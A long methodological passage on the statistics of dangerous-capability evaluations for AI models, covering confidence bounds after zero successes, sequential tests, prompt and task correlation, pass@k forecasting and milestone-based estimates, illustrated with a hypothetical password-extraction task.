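Deciding in advance to tolerate a success or two makes the test longer but fairer to the model. Statisticians call the chance that a test reaches the right conclusion its power. Here that means the chance that a model whose rate really is below the threshold passes. For the password threshold:

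| Successes allowed | Attempts needed | Chance of passing if p is half of p0 | Chance of passing if p is a tenth of p0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,920 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,625 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6,140 | 39% | 97% |

A model that never succeeds passes all three tests. A model whose success rate is half the threshold usually fails them, even though its rate is below the threshold. To give that model an 80% chance of passing, the evaluator would need to run about 19,000 attempts and allow up to 12 successes. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that the rate exceeds the threshold, and the evaluator should report only that the test did not establish that the capability is absent.

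Comparing the success rates of two models takes more attempts than putting an upper limit on the rate of one. Kaur calculates that 299 attempts without a success are enough to rule out a success rate of 1% at the 5% level. But an 80% chance of detecting the difference between rates of 1% and 0.5% requires about 3,679 prompts per model. An evaluation large enough to support a claim that a model lacks a capability can therefore be far too small to show that a new model is less capable than the last.

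### Stopping early

Evaluators often look at the results as they come in. Stopping at the first success is harmless in a test that allows no successes, since the model has already failed it. But it is a problem if the evaluator changes the plan after a success.

Suppose they aim for 2,920 failures, see one success and extend the run to 4,625 attempts. After a second success they extend it again, to 6,140. Each row of the table above is valid on its own, but a model exactly at the threshold now has three chances to pass. It would pass about 9% of the time instead of 5%, and further extensions would raise that rate.

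*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) proposes a sequential probability ratio test. The evaluator updates the ratio of the likelihoods of two possible success rates after every attempt and stops when the ratio is high or low enough.

For the password task, the two rates might be the 0.10% threshold and a tenth of that, 0.01%. Each failure slightly favours the lower rate, while each success favours the threshold by 10 to 1. The evaluator could declare the capability absent once the results favour the lower rate by 20 to 1, and stop testing without declaring it absent once they favour the threshold by 5 to 1. If the true rate is at or above the threshold, the chance of the results ever favouring the lower rate by 20 to 1 is at most 1 in 20, however often the evaluator checks them.

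If the model never succeeds, this sequential test ends after about 3,245 attempts. A success in the first 750 attempts ends the test with the opposite conclusion, and a later success adds about 2,500 to the number of failures needed. The fixed test with comparable power allows one success and takes 4,625 attempts, so the sequential test takes 30% fewer when the model never succeeds.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report savings of up to 40% on average when the capability is truly absent. These savings must be relative to a fixed test that tolerates some successes, or to some other test longer than the simplest one, which takes 2,920 attempts. A model exactly at the threshold would fail every attempt in a run shorter than 2,920 more than 5% of the time, so no method with the same guarantee can declare absence sooner. An evaluator who expects no successes and has a tight budget therefore gains nothing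 from the sequential version.

A confidence sequence is more flexible because it lets the evaluator stop after any attempt. It gives an interval after each attempt, with a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true success rate. This flexibility usually reduces precision. After 300 failures, a simple version that averages the likelihood over a uniform prior gives an upper bound of 2.9% on the success rate, compared with 0.99% for a test of fixed length. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, try to recover some of the lost precision by using earlier models' results to choose which questions to ask next. Their method estimates a model's capability on a fixed set of questions, so it would not by itself support a claim about other tasks.

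### Several capabilities at once

Safety evaluations usually cover more than one dangerous capability. Suppose an evaluator tests ten, each with a 5% chance of a false claim of absence, and the model has all ten at exactly the threshold rate. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one capability looks absent is 40%.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi offer two corrections. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of capabilities, so each of the ten capabilities is allowed 0.5%. This raises the number of failures needed per capability from 2,920 to about 5,165. The number less than doubles because it grows only logarithmically as the permitted error shrinks.

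Simes's correction is less strict. For each capability, the evaluator computes a p-value, the chance that a model at the threshold would do as badly as this one did. The evaluator then sorts the ten p-values and compares the smallest with 0.5%, the next with 1%, and so on up to 5% for the largest. Simes's test can show only that at least one of the ten capabilities is absent, but procedures built on it can identify which. If the tests are independent, the evaluator can use these procedures to declare all ten absent when every p-value is at most 5%.

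Testing each capability at the 5% level without correcting for multiple tests is reasonable when the claim is that the model lacks all ten. To make this claim wrongly, the evaluator has to be wrong about a capability the model has, and the test for that capability wrongly indicates that it is absent at most 5% of the time. Correction matters when the evaluator reports whichever capabilities passed, because then every test is another chance to make a false claim.

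A blanket claim has the opposite problem, because it can easily fail testing even when it is true. If a model's success rate is a tenth of the threshold on each of the ten tasks, it has a 74% chance of passing each zero-success test but only a 5% chance of passing all ten. Allowing two successes per test raises the chance of passing all ten to 77% but requires about twice as many attempts.

### Weighing the failures as evidence

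A bound at 95% confidence does not show how far the failures should change anyone's mind. Kaur's likelihood ratio does, by comparing two specific rates. Let p1 be a worrying success rate and r × p1 an acceptable one, where r is now a fraction such as one half. After n failures, the likelihood ratio is

Λ = [(1 − p1) / (1 − r × p1)]^n

A ratio of 0.1 means that the failures favour the acceptable rate by 10 to 1. To reach a target ratio τ, the evaluator needs about −ln τ / (p1(1 − r)) failures. Kaur gives these numbers for r = one half:

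| Standard of evidence | Worrying rate 1% | Worrying rate 0.1% | Worrying rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the acceptable rate 2 to 1 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| At most a 5% chance of a clean run at the worrying rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Favours the acceptable rate 10 to 1 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Favours the acceptable rate 100 to 1 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The 5% standard is the same as the zero-success bound, and the table shows that it is modest. The 2,920 failures needed for the password claim would be 20 times as likely if the true rate were zero as if it were at the threshold, but only about 4.5 times as likely if it were half the threshold. The 300 existing failures are less than 1.2 times as likely at half the threshold as at the threshold, so they should barely sway someone who was undecided between those two rates.

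One success in 300 attempts can favour either the worrying rate or the acceptable rate, depending on what those rates are. If they are 1% and 0.5%, the result favours the acceptable rate by about 2.3 to 1, because a 1% rate would produce three successes on average. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result favours the worrying rate by 1.7 to 1.

Kaur's formula for the target ratio is τ = 1 / (L × O), where L is the harm of releasing a dangerous model divided by the harm of delaying a safe one, and O is the odds, before testing, that the rate is the worrying one. At a worrying rate of 1%, the earlier example of L = 100 and even odds requires the 915 failures in the table. If the evaluator starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the rate is the worrying one, the requirement rises to about 1,350. With odds of 1 to 9, it falls to 478. People with different expectations can therefore reasonably disagree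 about whether the same run of failures is enough.

The formula also gives a rate below which no feasible test is informative. If an evaluator can make at most 100,000 independent attempts and wants the failures to favour half the worrying rate over the full rate by at least 2 to 1, the worrying rate must be above about 0.0014%, or 1 in 72,000. For 100 to 1, it must be above 0.009%. Making ten times as many attempts would lower these limits tenfold. But the version of the password claim that covers 1,000 users has a threshold of about 0.0001%, well below both limits, so even 100,000 straight failures would not support it.

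Kaur's solution is to use a more discriminating test rather than a longer one. Suppose a full campaign by skilled testers would succeed 90% of the time with a capable model and appear to succeed 10% of the time with an incapable one. One failed campaign then favours incapability by 9 to 1. Getting the same evidence from single prompts would take roughly 4,400 failures if each prompt had a 0.1% chance of success with a capable model and a 0.05% chance of apparent success with an incapable one. Three independent failed campaigns favour incapability by 729 to 1. But if the campaign would appear to succeed 85% of the time with an incapable model, one failure favours incapability by only 1.5 to 1. The evaluator has to measure the 90% rate on a model known to have the capability. Repeated campaigns count as independent only if each starts afresh, with different testers or a new random seed.

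## How many prompts and tasks are enough

The 1% bound on the password model's success rate assumes the 300 failures are independent. But they came from only 20 prompts, and attempts on the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together.

In the extreme case, each prompt either always works or never does. The 14 attempts after the first on each prompt then add no information, so the evaluator effectively has 20 observations, for which the zero-success bound is 14%. Up to 14% of the wordings a security tester might plausibly write could therefore unlock the password, and a thousand attempts on each of the same 20 prompts would not lower that figure. At 14%, a user who tried a new wording each time would need about seven tries on average to succeed.

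Repeats are more useful when a working prompt succeeds only some of the time, because all 15 attempts with it may fail. For two ways of making 300 attempts, the last two columns below give the largest share of prompts that could work, at 95% confidence.

| Success rate of a working prompt | Chance that 15 attempts reveal it | 20 prompts, 15 attempts each | 300 prompts, 1 attempt each |
|---|---|---|---|
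| 100% | 100% | 14% | 1.0% |
| 20% | 96% | 14% | 5.0% |
| 5% | 54% | 26% | 20% |
| 1% | 14% | 99% | 99% |

If working prompts succeed 5% of the time, making 100 attempts on each of the 20 prompts would lower the bound from 26% to 14%. More attempts on the same prompts would barely lower it further. Using a new prompt for every attempt never gives a worse bound and usually gives a much better one.

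The same arithmetic applies to tasks. The invented evaluation used one server, and a single failure gives an upper bound of 95% on the share of similar servers the model could break into, so it might be able to break into nearly all the others. The model would have to fail on all of 59 servers to bring that bound below 5%, and on all of 299 to bring it below 1%.

### Splitting the variance

Suppose an evaluator runs T tasks, puts each of them in the same P prompts, and makes R attempts at every combination. The variance of the average score is then

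V(task)/T + V(prompt)/P + V(task × prompt)/(T × P) + V(attempt)/(T × P × R)

V(task) measures how much success rates differ between tasks, and V(prompt) measures how much better some prompts are than others across all tasks. V(task × prompt) measures how much a prompt's advantage depends on the task, and V(attempt) measures the randomness that remains when the task and prompt stay the same. The number of repeats, R, appears only in the last term, so increasing it cannot reduce the other three.

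This simplifies a formula from *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026). The full formula also covers temperature and the choice of judge (a language model that scores the answers). For agents, Messing counts a different harness as a different prompt.

Messing projected that using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each on a 141-item safety benchmark would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repeats would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. Most of the gain came from adding judges, because they disagreed about borderline answers, while the wording of the prompt hardly mattered.

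Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the limits of repetition more directly by running 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, with two prompts and five attempts per prompt. On average, a model's five attempts at a problem all succeeded or all failed about 80% of the time. For the median model, unlimited repeats would narrow the confidence interval by at most 14%. Making five attempts per problem instead of one would reduce the variance by about 20%, while using five times as many problems would reduce it by 80%.

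These figures come from a sampling temperature of 0.3, and Zhou and colleagues warn that repeats would be more useful at higher temperatures. Repeats would also be more useful on problems of medium difficulty, whereas many of the problems they used were either easy or far too hard for a given model.

### The design effect

A single number, the intraclass correlation ρ, describes how strongly attempts in the same group resemble each other. It is the variance between groups divided by the total variance. At ρ = 0 the attempts are independent, and at ρ = 1 all attempts in a group have the same outcome. With m attempts per group, the design effect is

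1 + (m − 1)ρ

The effective sample size is the number of attempts divided by the design effect. In the password evaluation, each prompt is a group of m = 15 attempts. At ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 2.4, so the 300 attempts carry as much information as 125 independent ones.

Kaur calls it a "first-order heuristic" to use the effective sample size in a formula meant for independent attempts. The design effect describes the variance of an average, while the bound depends on the chance of seeing no successes. Kaur instead recommends the beta-binomial model, which gives each prompt its own success rate, drawn from a Beta(a, b) distribution. The previous section used this distribution for uncertainty about one rate, but here it describes real differences between prompts. The average rate is a/(a + b), and ρ is 1/(a + b + 1).

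The chance that all m attempts on one prompt fail is the product of (b + j)/(a + b + j) for j from 0 to m − 1. The evaluator raises this to the power of the number of prompts and looks for the average rate at which the result is 5%. For the 300 failures, the two methods give these upper bounds on the average success rate:

| ρ | Effective sample size | Bound from the design effect | Bound from the beta-binomial |
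|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 0.99% | 0.99% |
| 0.1 | 125 | 2.4% | 1.6% |
| 0.3 | 58 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| 0.5 | 37.5 | 7.7% | 4.5% |
| 0.74 | 26 | 11% | 7.4% |
| 1 | 20 | 14% | 14% |

The design effect gives a higher bound here, so it is the more cautious choice for claiming that a capability is absent. The beta-binomial bound depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. If a few prompts all work equally well and the rest never work, the bound at ρ = 0.1 is 1.9%. Kaur advises evaluators to report both the exact bound for the nominal number of attempts and a bound that allows for the correlation.

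The evaluator has to estimate ρ from easier tasks, where the model sometimes succeeds, or from other models. The 300 failures can't be used because when every attempt fails, there is no variance between or within prompts, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

Zhou and colleagues found correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 between attempts on the same programming problem, with a median of 0.74. They grouped attempts by problem, not by prompt within one problem, so these numbers are only a rough guide to the password task. Running the same 20 prompts on an easier server would give a better estimate of ρ. This may not take many attempts, since Zhou and colleagues predicted ρ to within about 0.1 on average from two or three attempts on half of their problems.

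Finding easier tasks may take some testing. NIST found that the difficulty question writers had assigned to a set of science questions was only weakly related to how difficult 22 language models found them. Even a good estimate of ρ from an easy server may not hold on a hard one, where perhaps only one unusual prompt works. An evaluator should therefore also give the bound for ρ = 1, which needs no estimate.

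### Two denominators

The model card for Claude 2 gives the number of flagged prompts (4 of 328) but not the number of flagged responses among the 1,640 that Anthropic sampled. Kaur calculates an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. If each flagged prompt had between one and five flagged responses, the observed rate per response was between 0.24% and 1.22%.

According to the card, about half the sampled responses were affected in one of the four cases. Kaur points out that this describes intraclass correlation in words, since an average response was far less likely to be flagged. The card gives no value for the correlation, ρ, which readers would need to calculate a per-response interval.

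The choice of denominator would matter even more if nothing had been flagged. Counting 328 prompts would give an upper bound of 0.91%, while counting 1,640 responses as independent would give 0.18%, even though the evaluator would have tested the same prompts.

### Mixed models

A design effect corrects for one kind of grouping, but attempts in real evaluations are grouped by task, prompt and model at once. The mixed models that NIST favours can handle all of these groupings together. In a simple version, the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), equal the AI model's ability minus the question's difficulty. The evaluator estimates each AI model's ability separately but treats the difficulties as draws from a common distribution, which allows conclusions about questions that were not in the evaluation.

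The method also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST compares two sets of reasoning problems on which the models averaged about 83%. On problems about simple tables of data, the models were relatively consistent on each question, but their scores varied more between questions. On problems about the validity of logical arguments, the opposite was true. Repeating questions would therefore provide more information about the logic problems, while adding new questions would provide more about the table problems.

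An evaluator can model variation between prompts in the same way. Suppose the password model's log-odds of success are −7 with a typical prompt and vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 2. The typical prompt succeeds 0.09% of the time, just below the 0.10% threshold. But about one prompt in 44 is at least two standard deviations better and succeeds at least 4.7% of the time. This model would still fail all 300 attempts about 28% of the time.

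When an AI model never succeeds, the best-fitting ability in a mixed model is minus infinity, and the results can't be used to estimate how much prompts vary. The evaluator can estimate question difficulties and the variation between prompts from other AI models' results, and put a prior on the tested model's ability. The conclusion then depends partly on how closely those other models resemble the tested one.

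### How much wording matters

*Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes two early studies suggesting that a prompt's format and wording matter enormously. Sclar and colleagues (2023) found that subtle changes to a prompt's format could shift the accuracy of open-source models by up to 76 percentage points on some tasks. A format that helped one model often did little for another. Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) found that model rankings also changed with the wording, and proposed summary measures such as the average over many prompts.

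In 2022, Suzgun and colleagues gave Google's PaLM models a set of difficult tasks called BIG-Bench Hard. On one of them, Web of Lies, models of every size scored about 50% with the standard prompt, no better than guessing. With chain-of-thought prompts, whose examples spell out the reasoning before the answer, accuracy rose with model size from about 45% to about 100%. An evaluator who used only the standard prompt could have concluded that the largest model lacked the ability, however many attempts they made. Many current models write out their reasoning without such a prompt, so this mistake is now less likely.

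PromptEval, a method from Polo and colleagues, reduces the number of model responses needed to test many prompt wordings. It gives each prompt template a quality and each question a difficulty, and predicts the result from the difference between them. It runs only a small fraction of the template-question combinations, spread so that every template and every question gets about the same number of attempts. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, it could estimate how scores varied across 100 templates using only as many responses as two ordinary runs.

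For a claim that a model lacks a capability, this approach works better in preparation than as the final test. It can identify good templates only if the model sometimes succeeds. Its basic form also assumes that a good template helps equally with every question, so it could miss one that helps only with the task at issue.

More recent work suggests that much of the reported sensitivity came from scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested 7 models on 6 benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. Some common scoring methods compare the probabilities of fixed answers or look for an exact format, so they can reject correct answers with unexpected wording. With one such method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on a set of science questions had a standard deviation of 0.28 across templates. When another language model judged the answers instead, the standard deviation fell to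 0.005. On mathematics problems, a scoring program that recognised equivalent expressions was about as stable as the judge.

*Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of this. A model answered correctly when asked at which city the Blue and White Niles meet. When the question asked for a "geographical location" instead, the model answered "Sudan's confluence", which was marked wrong because the expected answer was Khartoum, though the rewording had arguably made the new answer acceptable.

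A stable average can still hide changes on individual questions. For each benchmark, Hua and colleagues had people check one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, the answers were correct under some templates and incorrect under others, and this share was 48% on a set of difficult science questions. Some of these changes could be lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests. But an evaluator who tried only one template on a hard question could easily have picked a template that failed.

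*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim et al., 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on paraphrased questions and on questions with typos, extra spaces or added context. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, the worst paraphrase lowered Claude's accuracy by 0.4 points on average, compared to 6.5 points for the worst word-level change. GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, lost 5.7 points to paraphrases. The changes to the questions could account for about half the variance in correctness for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. These estimates are upper limits, because the study ran each version of a question only once and could not separate the effect of a prompt from random variation.

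The same figures show why extra prompts can't replace extra tasks. If a quarter of the variance lies within questions and three quarters between them, different versions of the same question have a correlation of about 0.75. Twenty prompts for one task would then give about as much information as 1.3 independent tasks, or 1.9 if the correlation were 0.5.

### The average prompt and the best one

Most of these studies measure how much a typical change of wording affects a score. But a claim that a model lacks a capability depends on the best prompt a user could realistically find. If 99 prompts always fail and the hundredth always works, the average success rate is 1%, but a user who knows the hundredth prompt succeeds every time.

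*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau and colleagues, 2026) offers helpful reasoning here, although it varies the wording of multiple-choice answers, not prompts. It scores each answer by the paraphrase to which the model assigns the highest probability, because the aim is to test whether the model knows the answer in any form. An average over paraphrases would measure how consistently the model recognises the answer.

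Janeiro and colleagues also show that choosing the best of many versions can inflate a score. Taking the best paraphrase only for the correct answers raised the accuracy of their English models by about 8 to 14 points, because it gave those answers an unfair advantage. They therefore take the best paraphrase for the wrong answers too. An evaluator who searches for a good prompt faces a similar problem, because a long search may produce a lucky success. The evaluator can address this by testing the winning prompt again with fresh attempts, preferably on tasks that were not used in the search.

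Polo and colleagues suggest using the 95th percentile of scores across prompt templates to estimate what an expert prompt writer could achieve. A random sample of 20 prompts has a 64% chance of including at least one from the top 5%, and a sample of 59 has a 95% chance. But even the top 5% of a pool of paraphrases may perform poorly if everyone who wrote them missed the same useful technique.

Random paraphrases are especially likely to miss such a trick. For the variance formula to make sense, Messing requires all prompts to keep the same task, answer format and level of reasoning, so moving from a direct answer to chain-of-thought would count as a different test design. This rule makes sense for measuring how noisy a score is, but it excludes the change that made Web of Lies solvable, and a hundred paraphrases of the direct question might all have failed.

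Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, reports average improvements of about 6% in summarization, text completion and title writing when a trained model reworded the instructions. These averages don't show how much the best rewording could help on a task that a model almost never solves.

Predicting which wording will work is also difficult. Razavi and colleagues generated nine rewordings for each of 11,469 trivia questions and tested several ways to predict whether a model would answer correctly. On one of their two datasets, the models' predictions about their own answers were right only 47 to 52% of the time, and a trained text classifier reached 66%.

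Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, consider a model that faces many environments, such as types of task or styles of prompt. They prove that if results in one environment provide no information about the others, an evaluator has to sample essentially all of them to estimate the extreme case, even when choosing each test based on earlier results.

To rule out that any of 1,000 unrelated prompts succeeds at least 10% of the time, an evaluator needs 29 failures on each prompt, or 29,000 in total. Wu and colleagues show that the number can fall sharply when the environments overlap, because each test then provides evidence about several of them. Skilled prompt writers rely on this kind of overlap, since if asking for a plan helps with one server, it will probably help with the next.

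### A search counts once

A serious search uses what the evaluator learns from each failure. For example, the evaluator might read the model's log, see that the model misunderstood an error message, and change the prompt. This makes the search more powerful than trying random paraphrases, but the attempts are no longer independent. Kaur counts the whole search as one trial and thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the statistics by counting each attempt as a separate trial.

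If one tester developed the 20 password prompts this way over two days, the 300 failures count as one failed search. They still bound the success rate of those particular prompts. But the evaluator has only one observation to support the claim that another two-day search would fail, so the zero-success bound for that claim is again 95%. Five failed searches would lower it to 45%, provided that each started afresh.

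One failed search, like the skilled campaigns in the previous section, can still be better evidence than many failed paraphrases if the evaluator knows how often such a search succeeds with a capable model.

### Dividing the budget

To measure an average score, Messing recommends adding tasks first, then prompts, then repeated attempts. On MMLU, this meant running a pilot with 30 questions, adding the remaining 170 in the pool, and only then adding prompts. Spending the same budget on one prompt with three attempts per question led to an error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large. Using one prompt and one attempt per question worked well until the questions ran out, after which a bigger budget brought no improvement.

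New tasks can be expensive, however. Zhou and colleagues calculate the number of attempts per task that gives the most precise average for a fixed budget:

R = √[(V(within) / V(between)) × (cost of a task / cost of an attempt)]

V(within) is the variance between attempts on the same task, and V(between) is the variance between tasks. In their data, V(within) was about 0.28 times V(between). If building a new server costs $200 and an attempt costs $2, the formula gives about five attempts per server.

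Finding a rare success calls for more repeats than measuring an average. Suppose some of the servers are vulnerable to the model, and that it breaks into a vulnerable one in 20% of attempts, with a different prompt each time. The $5,840 that would pay for 2,920 attempts at the existing server could buy any of these designs:

| Servers | Attempts per server | Largest share of servers that could be vulnerable after no successes |
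|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,820 | 95% |
| 20 | 46 | 14% |
| 25 | 16 | 12% |
| 28 | 4 | 17% |

About 15 attempts per server is best here, and if the model broke into vulnerable servers only 5% of the time, about 40 would be best. These attempts should use different prompts wherever possible, because writing another prompt takes far less work than building another server. The evaluator can rotate the prompts among the servers, as Polo and colleagues do, so that no prompt's results depend on one unusually hard server.

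The evaluator should spend part of the budget searching for effective prompts and scaffolds before the main test. They can develop these on a few servers, choose several approaches that differ in more than wording, and then run them on servers set aside for the main test. Repeating exactly the same prompt is worthwhile in a small pilot to estimate ρ, and when a promising prompt may work only occasionally.

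None of these designs comes close to supporting the original password claim for the whole class of servers. If the model succeeds in 20% of attempts on vulnerable servers, its average success rate is below 0.10% only if fewer than 0.5% of servers are vulnerable. To show this, the evaluator would need about 620 servers with 15 failed attempts on each, which would cost about $143,000. The $5,840 budget is enough only if the claim is about the one server the evaluator already has.

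## Success rates too low to observe directly

Supporting a password claim that covers 1,000 users would take 2.92 million failed attempts, and a long agent task can cost twenty times the hypothetical $2 per attempt. An evaluator who can't afford that many attempts can look for indirect evidence, such as the model's results on related tasks, its success at separate steps, how much help it needs, or signs of knowledge in its internal states. This evidence all depends on assumptions that direct attempts don't need, and some estimates based on it have been badly wrong.

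### What pass@k measures

Researchers usually report repeated attempts as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over tasks. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced the standard estimator. For a task with n attempts, of which c succeeded, it is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures.

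Suppose the model gets into an easier server in 2 of 15 attempts. Of the 3,003 ways to choose 5 of the 15 attempts, 1,287 contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 1,287/3,003, or 57%. Putting the observed rate of 2/15 into 1 − (1 − p)^k instead gives 51%, and this method underestimates pass@k on average.

When there are no successes, c is zero and the two counts are equal, so the estimate is zero for every k up to n. The 300 password failures give an estimated pass@50 of zero, but they are also compatible with a success rate of 0.99%, at which pass@50 would be 39%. An estimated pass@300 of zero adds no information beyond the fact that all 300 attempts failed. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that the estimator is undefined for k above n.

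### What thousands of attempts found

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had several open models, all weak by current standards, attempt each problem up to 10,000 times. Gemma-2B, one of the smallest, succeeded in 0.02% of its attempts at 140 programming-contest problems, but it solved 7.1% of the problems at least once in 10,000 attempts each. An evaluator who tried each problem once would have had about a 97% chance of seeing no success.

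Pythia-160M solved 0.27% of a set of mathematics problems with one attempt per problem and 57% with 10,000. Some of those successes may be lucky guesses, since the scoring was based only on the final answer. Brown and colleagues checked for this with a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on easier problems. They read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers and found it sound in 96.

A rare success also helps a user only if they can recognise it. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 82.9% of the harder mathematics problems at least once in 100 attempts and 98.4% in 10,000. But when the final answer was chosen by majority vote or by a model that scores answers, accuracy hardly improved over the same range, from 40.5% to 41.4% at best. A password is easy to check, so the difficulty of recognising a correct answer would not protect the server.

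More attempts did not always help. All eight Pythia models failed all 10,000 attempts at every programming-contest problem, perhaps because they had seen less code in training. Ten thousand failures on one problem give an upper bound of 0.03% on its success rate. But even this many failures can be misleading if the scoring is wrong. The only grade-school mathematics problem that Llama-3-70B-Instruct never solved in 10,000 attempts had a wrong answer in the answer key.

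### Why the average improves slowly

For a single task, the chance that k attempts all fail shrinks exponentially as k grows. Averaged over many tasks, that chance often falls much more slowly, following a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, attribute this to differences in success rates between tasks.

If every task has a 50% success rate, only 0.1% of tasks will remain unsolved after 10 attempts. If success rates are instead spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the average is still 50%, but the share of tasks unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), which is 9.1% after 10 attempts and 1% after 100. The model solves the easy tasks within a few attempts, so nearly all the tasks left unsolved have very low success rates.

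More generally, if the density of success rates near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), the share of unsolved tasks falls in proportion to k^(−b) for large k. The even spread has b = 1. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the converse also holds under mild conditions. They found roughly this density near zero in the results of Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems, and in attempts to make commercial models answer 159 harmful requests. Llama 3 8B was an exception. Every request eventually succeeded, and the share that had not yet succeeded fell faster than a power law.

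*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the power law more directly. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) adds that failures fall faster than any power law if success rates close to zero are extremely uncommon. An evaluator therefore needs to know how common near-zero rates are before predicting what a model would achieve in a thousand attempts.

### The tasks a small test cannot see

If a model succeeds at a task 0.5% of the time, an evaluator who makes 15 attempts will see no successes 93% of the time, but a user who makes 1,000 attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once. The user's gain from persistence comes largely from tasks with success rates between roughly 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 15, and 15 attempts reveal very little about the lower end of that range.

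Adding tasks does not solve this problem. Suppose an evaluator makes one attempt at each of a million tasks and 10% succeed. The evaluator could get this result whether the model has a 10% success rate on every task, in which case pass@50 is 99.5%, or always solves a tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest, in which case pass@50 is 10%.

A second attempt at each task would distinguish these two cases, but not all others. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that for any n attempts per task and any k above n, two different spreads of success rates can produce the same results in the test but different values of pass@k. They measured how much this matters using the 10,000-attempt data from Brown and colleagues. For each set of problems, they calculated which failure rates after 1,000 attempts would be compatible with a test of 16 or 64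 attempts per problem:

| Model and problems | Unsolved after 1,000 attempts | Range compatible with 16 attempts | Range compatible with 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, harder mathematics | 6.7% | 0.09% to 17% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| Llama-3-70B, harder mathematics | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| Llama-3-70B, grade-school mathematics | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| Llama-3-70B, programming contests | 71% | 50% to 78% | 71% |

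These ranges assume an unlimited supply of similar problems, so they leave out the uncertainty from testing only 127 to 140. In the second row, the highest compatible failure rate is about 2,600 times the lowest. Going from 16 to 64 attempts helped enormously in these cases, but the benefit depends on the whole spread of success rates. Predicting the effect of many attempts requires many attempts at each task, so the usual advice to prefer new tasks over repeats does not apply here.

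Forecasters estimate success rates too low to observe by assuming a distribution for how success rates vary across prompts. Kazdan and colleagues use the beta-binomial model, with tasks in place of prompts, and give the next attempt to whichever task has the fewest successes so far. On tests with known results, their method predicted pass@k better than fitting a straight line to the logarithms. The straight-line fit sometimes forecast success rates above 100%, and it can also extrapolate a trend that holds only for small k.

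The beta-binomial model can still make large errors. For Llama-3-70B on grade-school mathematics, Singh and Singh found that it predicted a failure rate of 0.001% after 1,000 attempts, whereas the best estimate from the full data was 0.21%. One hard problem accounted for almost all the difference. On the other three sets of problems, the forecast somewhat understated the AI model's capability. Safety claims often concern success rates below 0.01%, but Kazdan and colleagues say they cannot test their forecasts in that range because they had only 10,000 attempts per problem.

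None of this helps an evaluator who has seen no successes on any task. The beta-binomial model then fits best when every success rate is zero, so it predicts no successes for any number of attempts. A cruder bound from Singh and Singh still works and assumes nothing about how success rates vary across tasks. If q is the share of tasks that fail all n attempts, the share that would fail all k attempts is at least q^(k/n) when k is at least n.

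The same bound applies to prompts. If the 20 password prompts are a random sample of the wordings a tester might use, their failures imply with 95% confidence that q is at least 86%. A user who picks one wording and repeats it 50 times would then fail at least 0.86^(50/15), or 61%, of the time, so the chance of success is at most 39%, the same limit as for 300 independent attempts. A user who keeps changing the wording could do much better. Reducing the 39% limit to the tolerated 5% would still take about 2,920 test attempts.

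### Multiplying the steps

Another approach is to test the model on parts of the task, where it succeeds more often. Phuong and colleagues (2024), of Google DeepMind, proposed this in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. If the model never succeeds in repeated runs of the whole task, they divide the task into milestones that it must reach in order. They start the model at each milestone as if it had completed the earlier ones, measure how often it reaches the next, and multiply these rates to estimate its success rate on the whole task.

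For the password task, suppose the model finds the vulnerable service in 50 of 100 attempts. Starting from there, it identifies the flaw in 10 of 100, and once it knows the flaw it recovers the password in 2 of 100. The estimated success rate is

0.50 × 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.001, or 0.10%

A hundred attempts at the whole task would probably all have failed, and only about five would have reached the final step. The method gives every step the same number of attempts, which makes the estimate more precise. In a simulation with two steps that each succeeded 5% of the time, its estimates had about a ninth of the variance of estimates from running the whole task, for roughly the same amount of computation.

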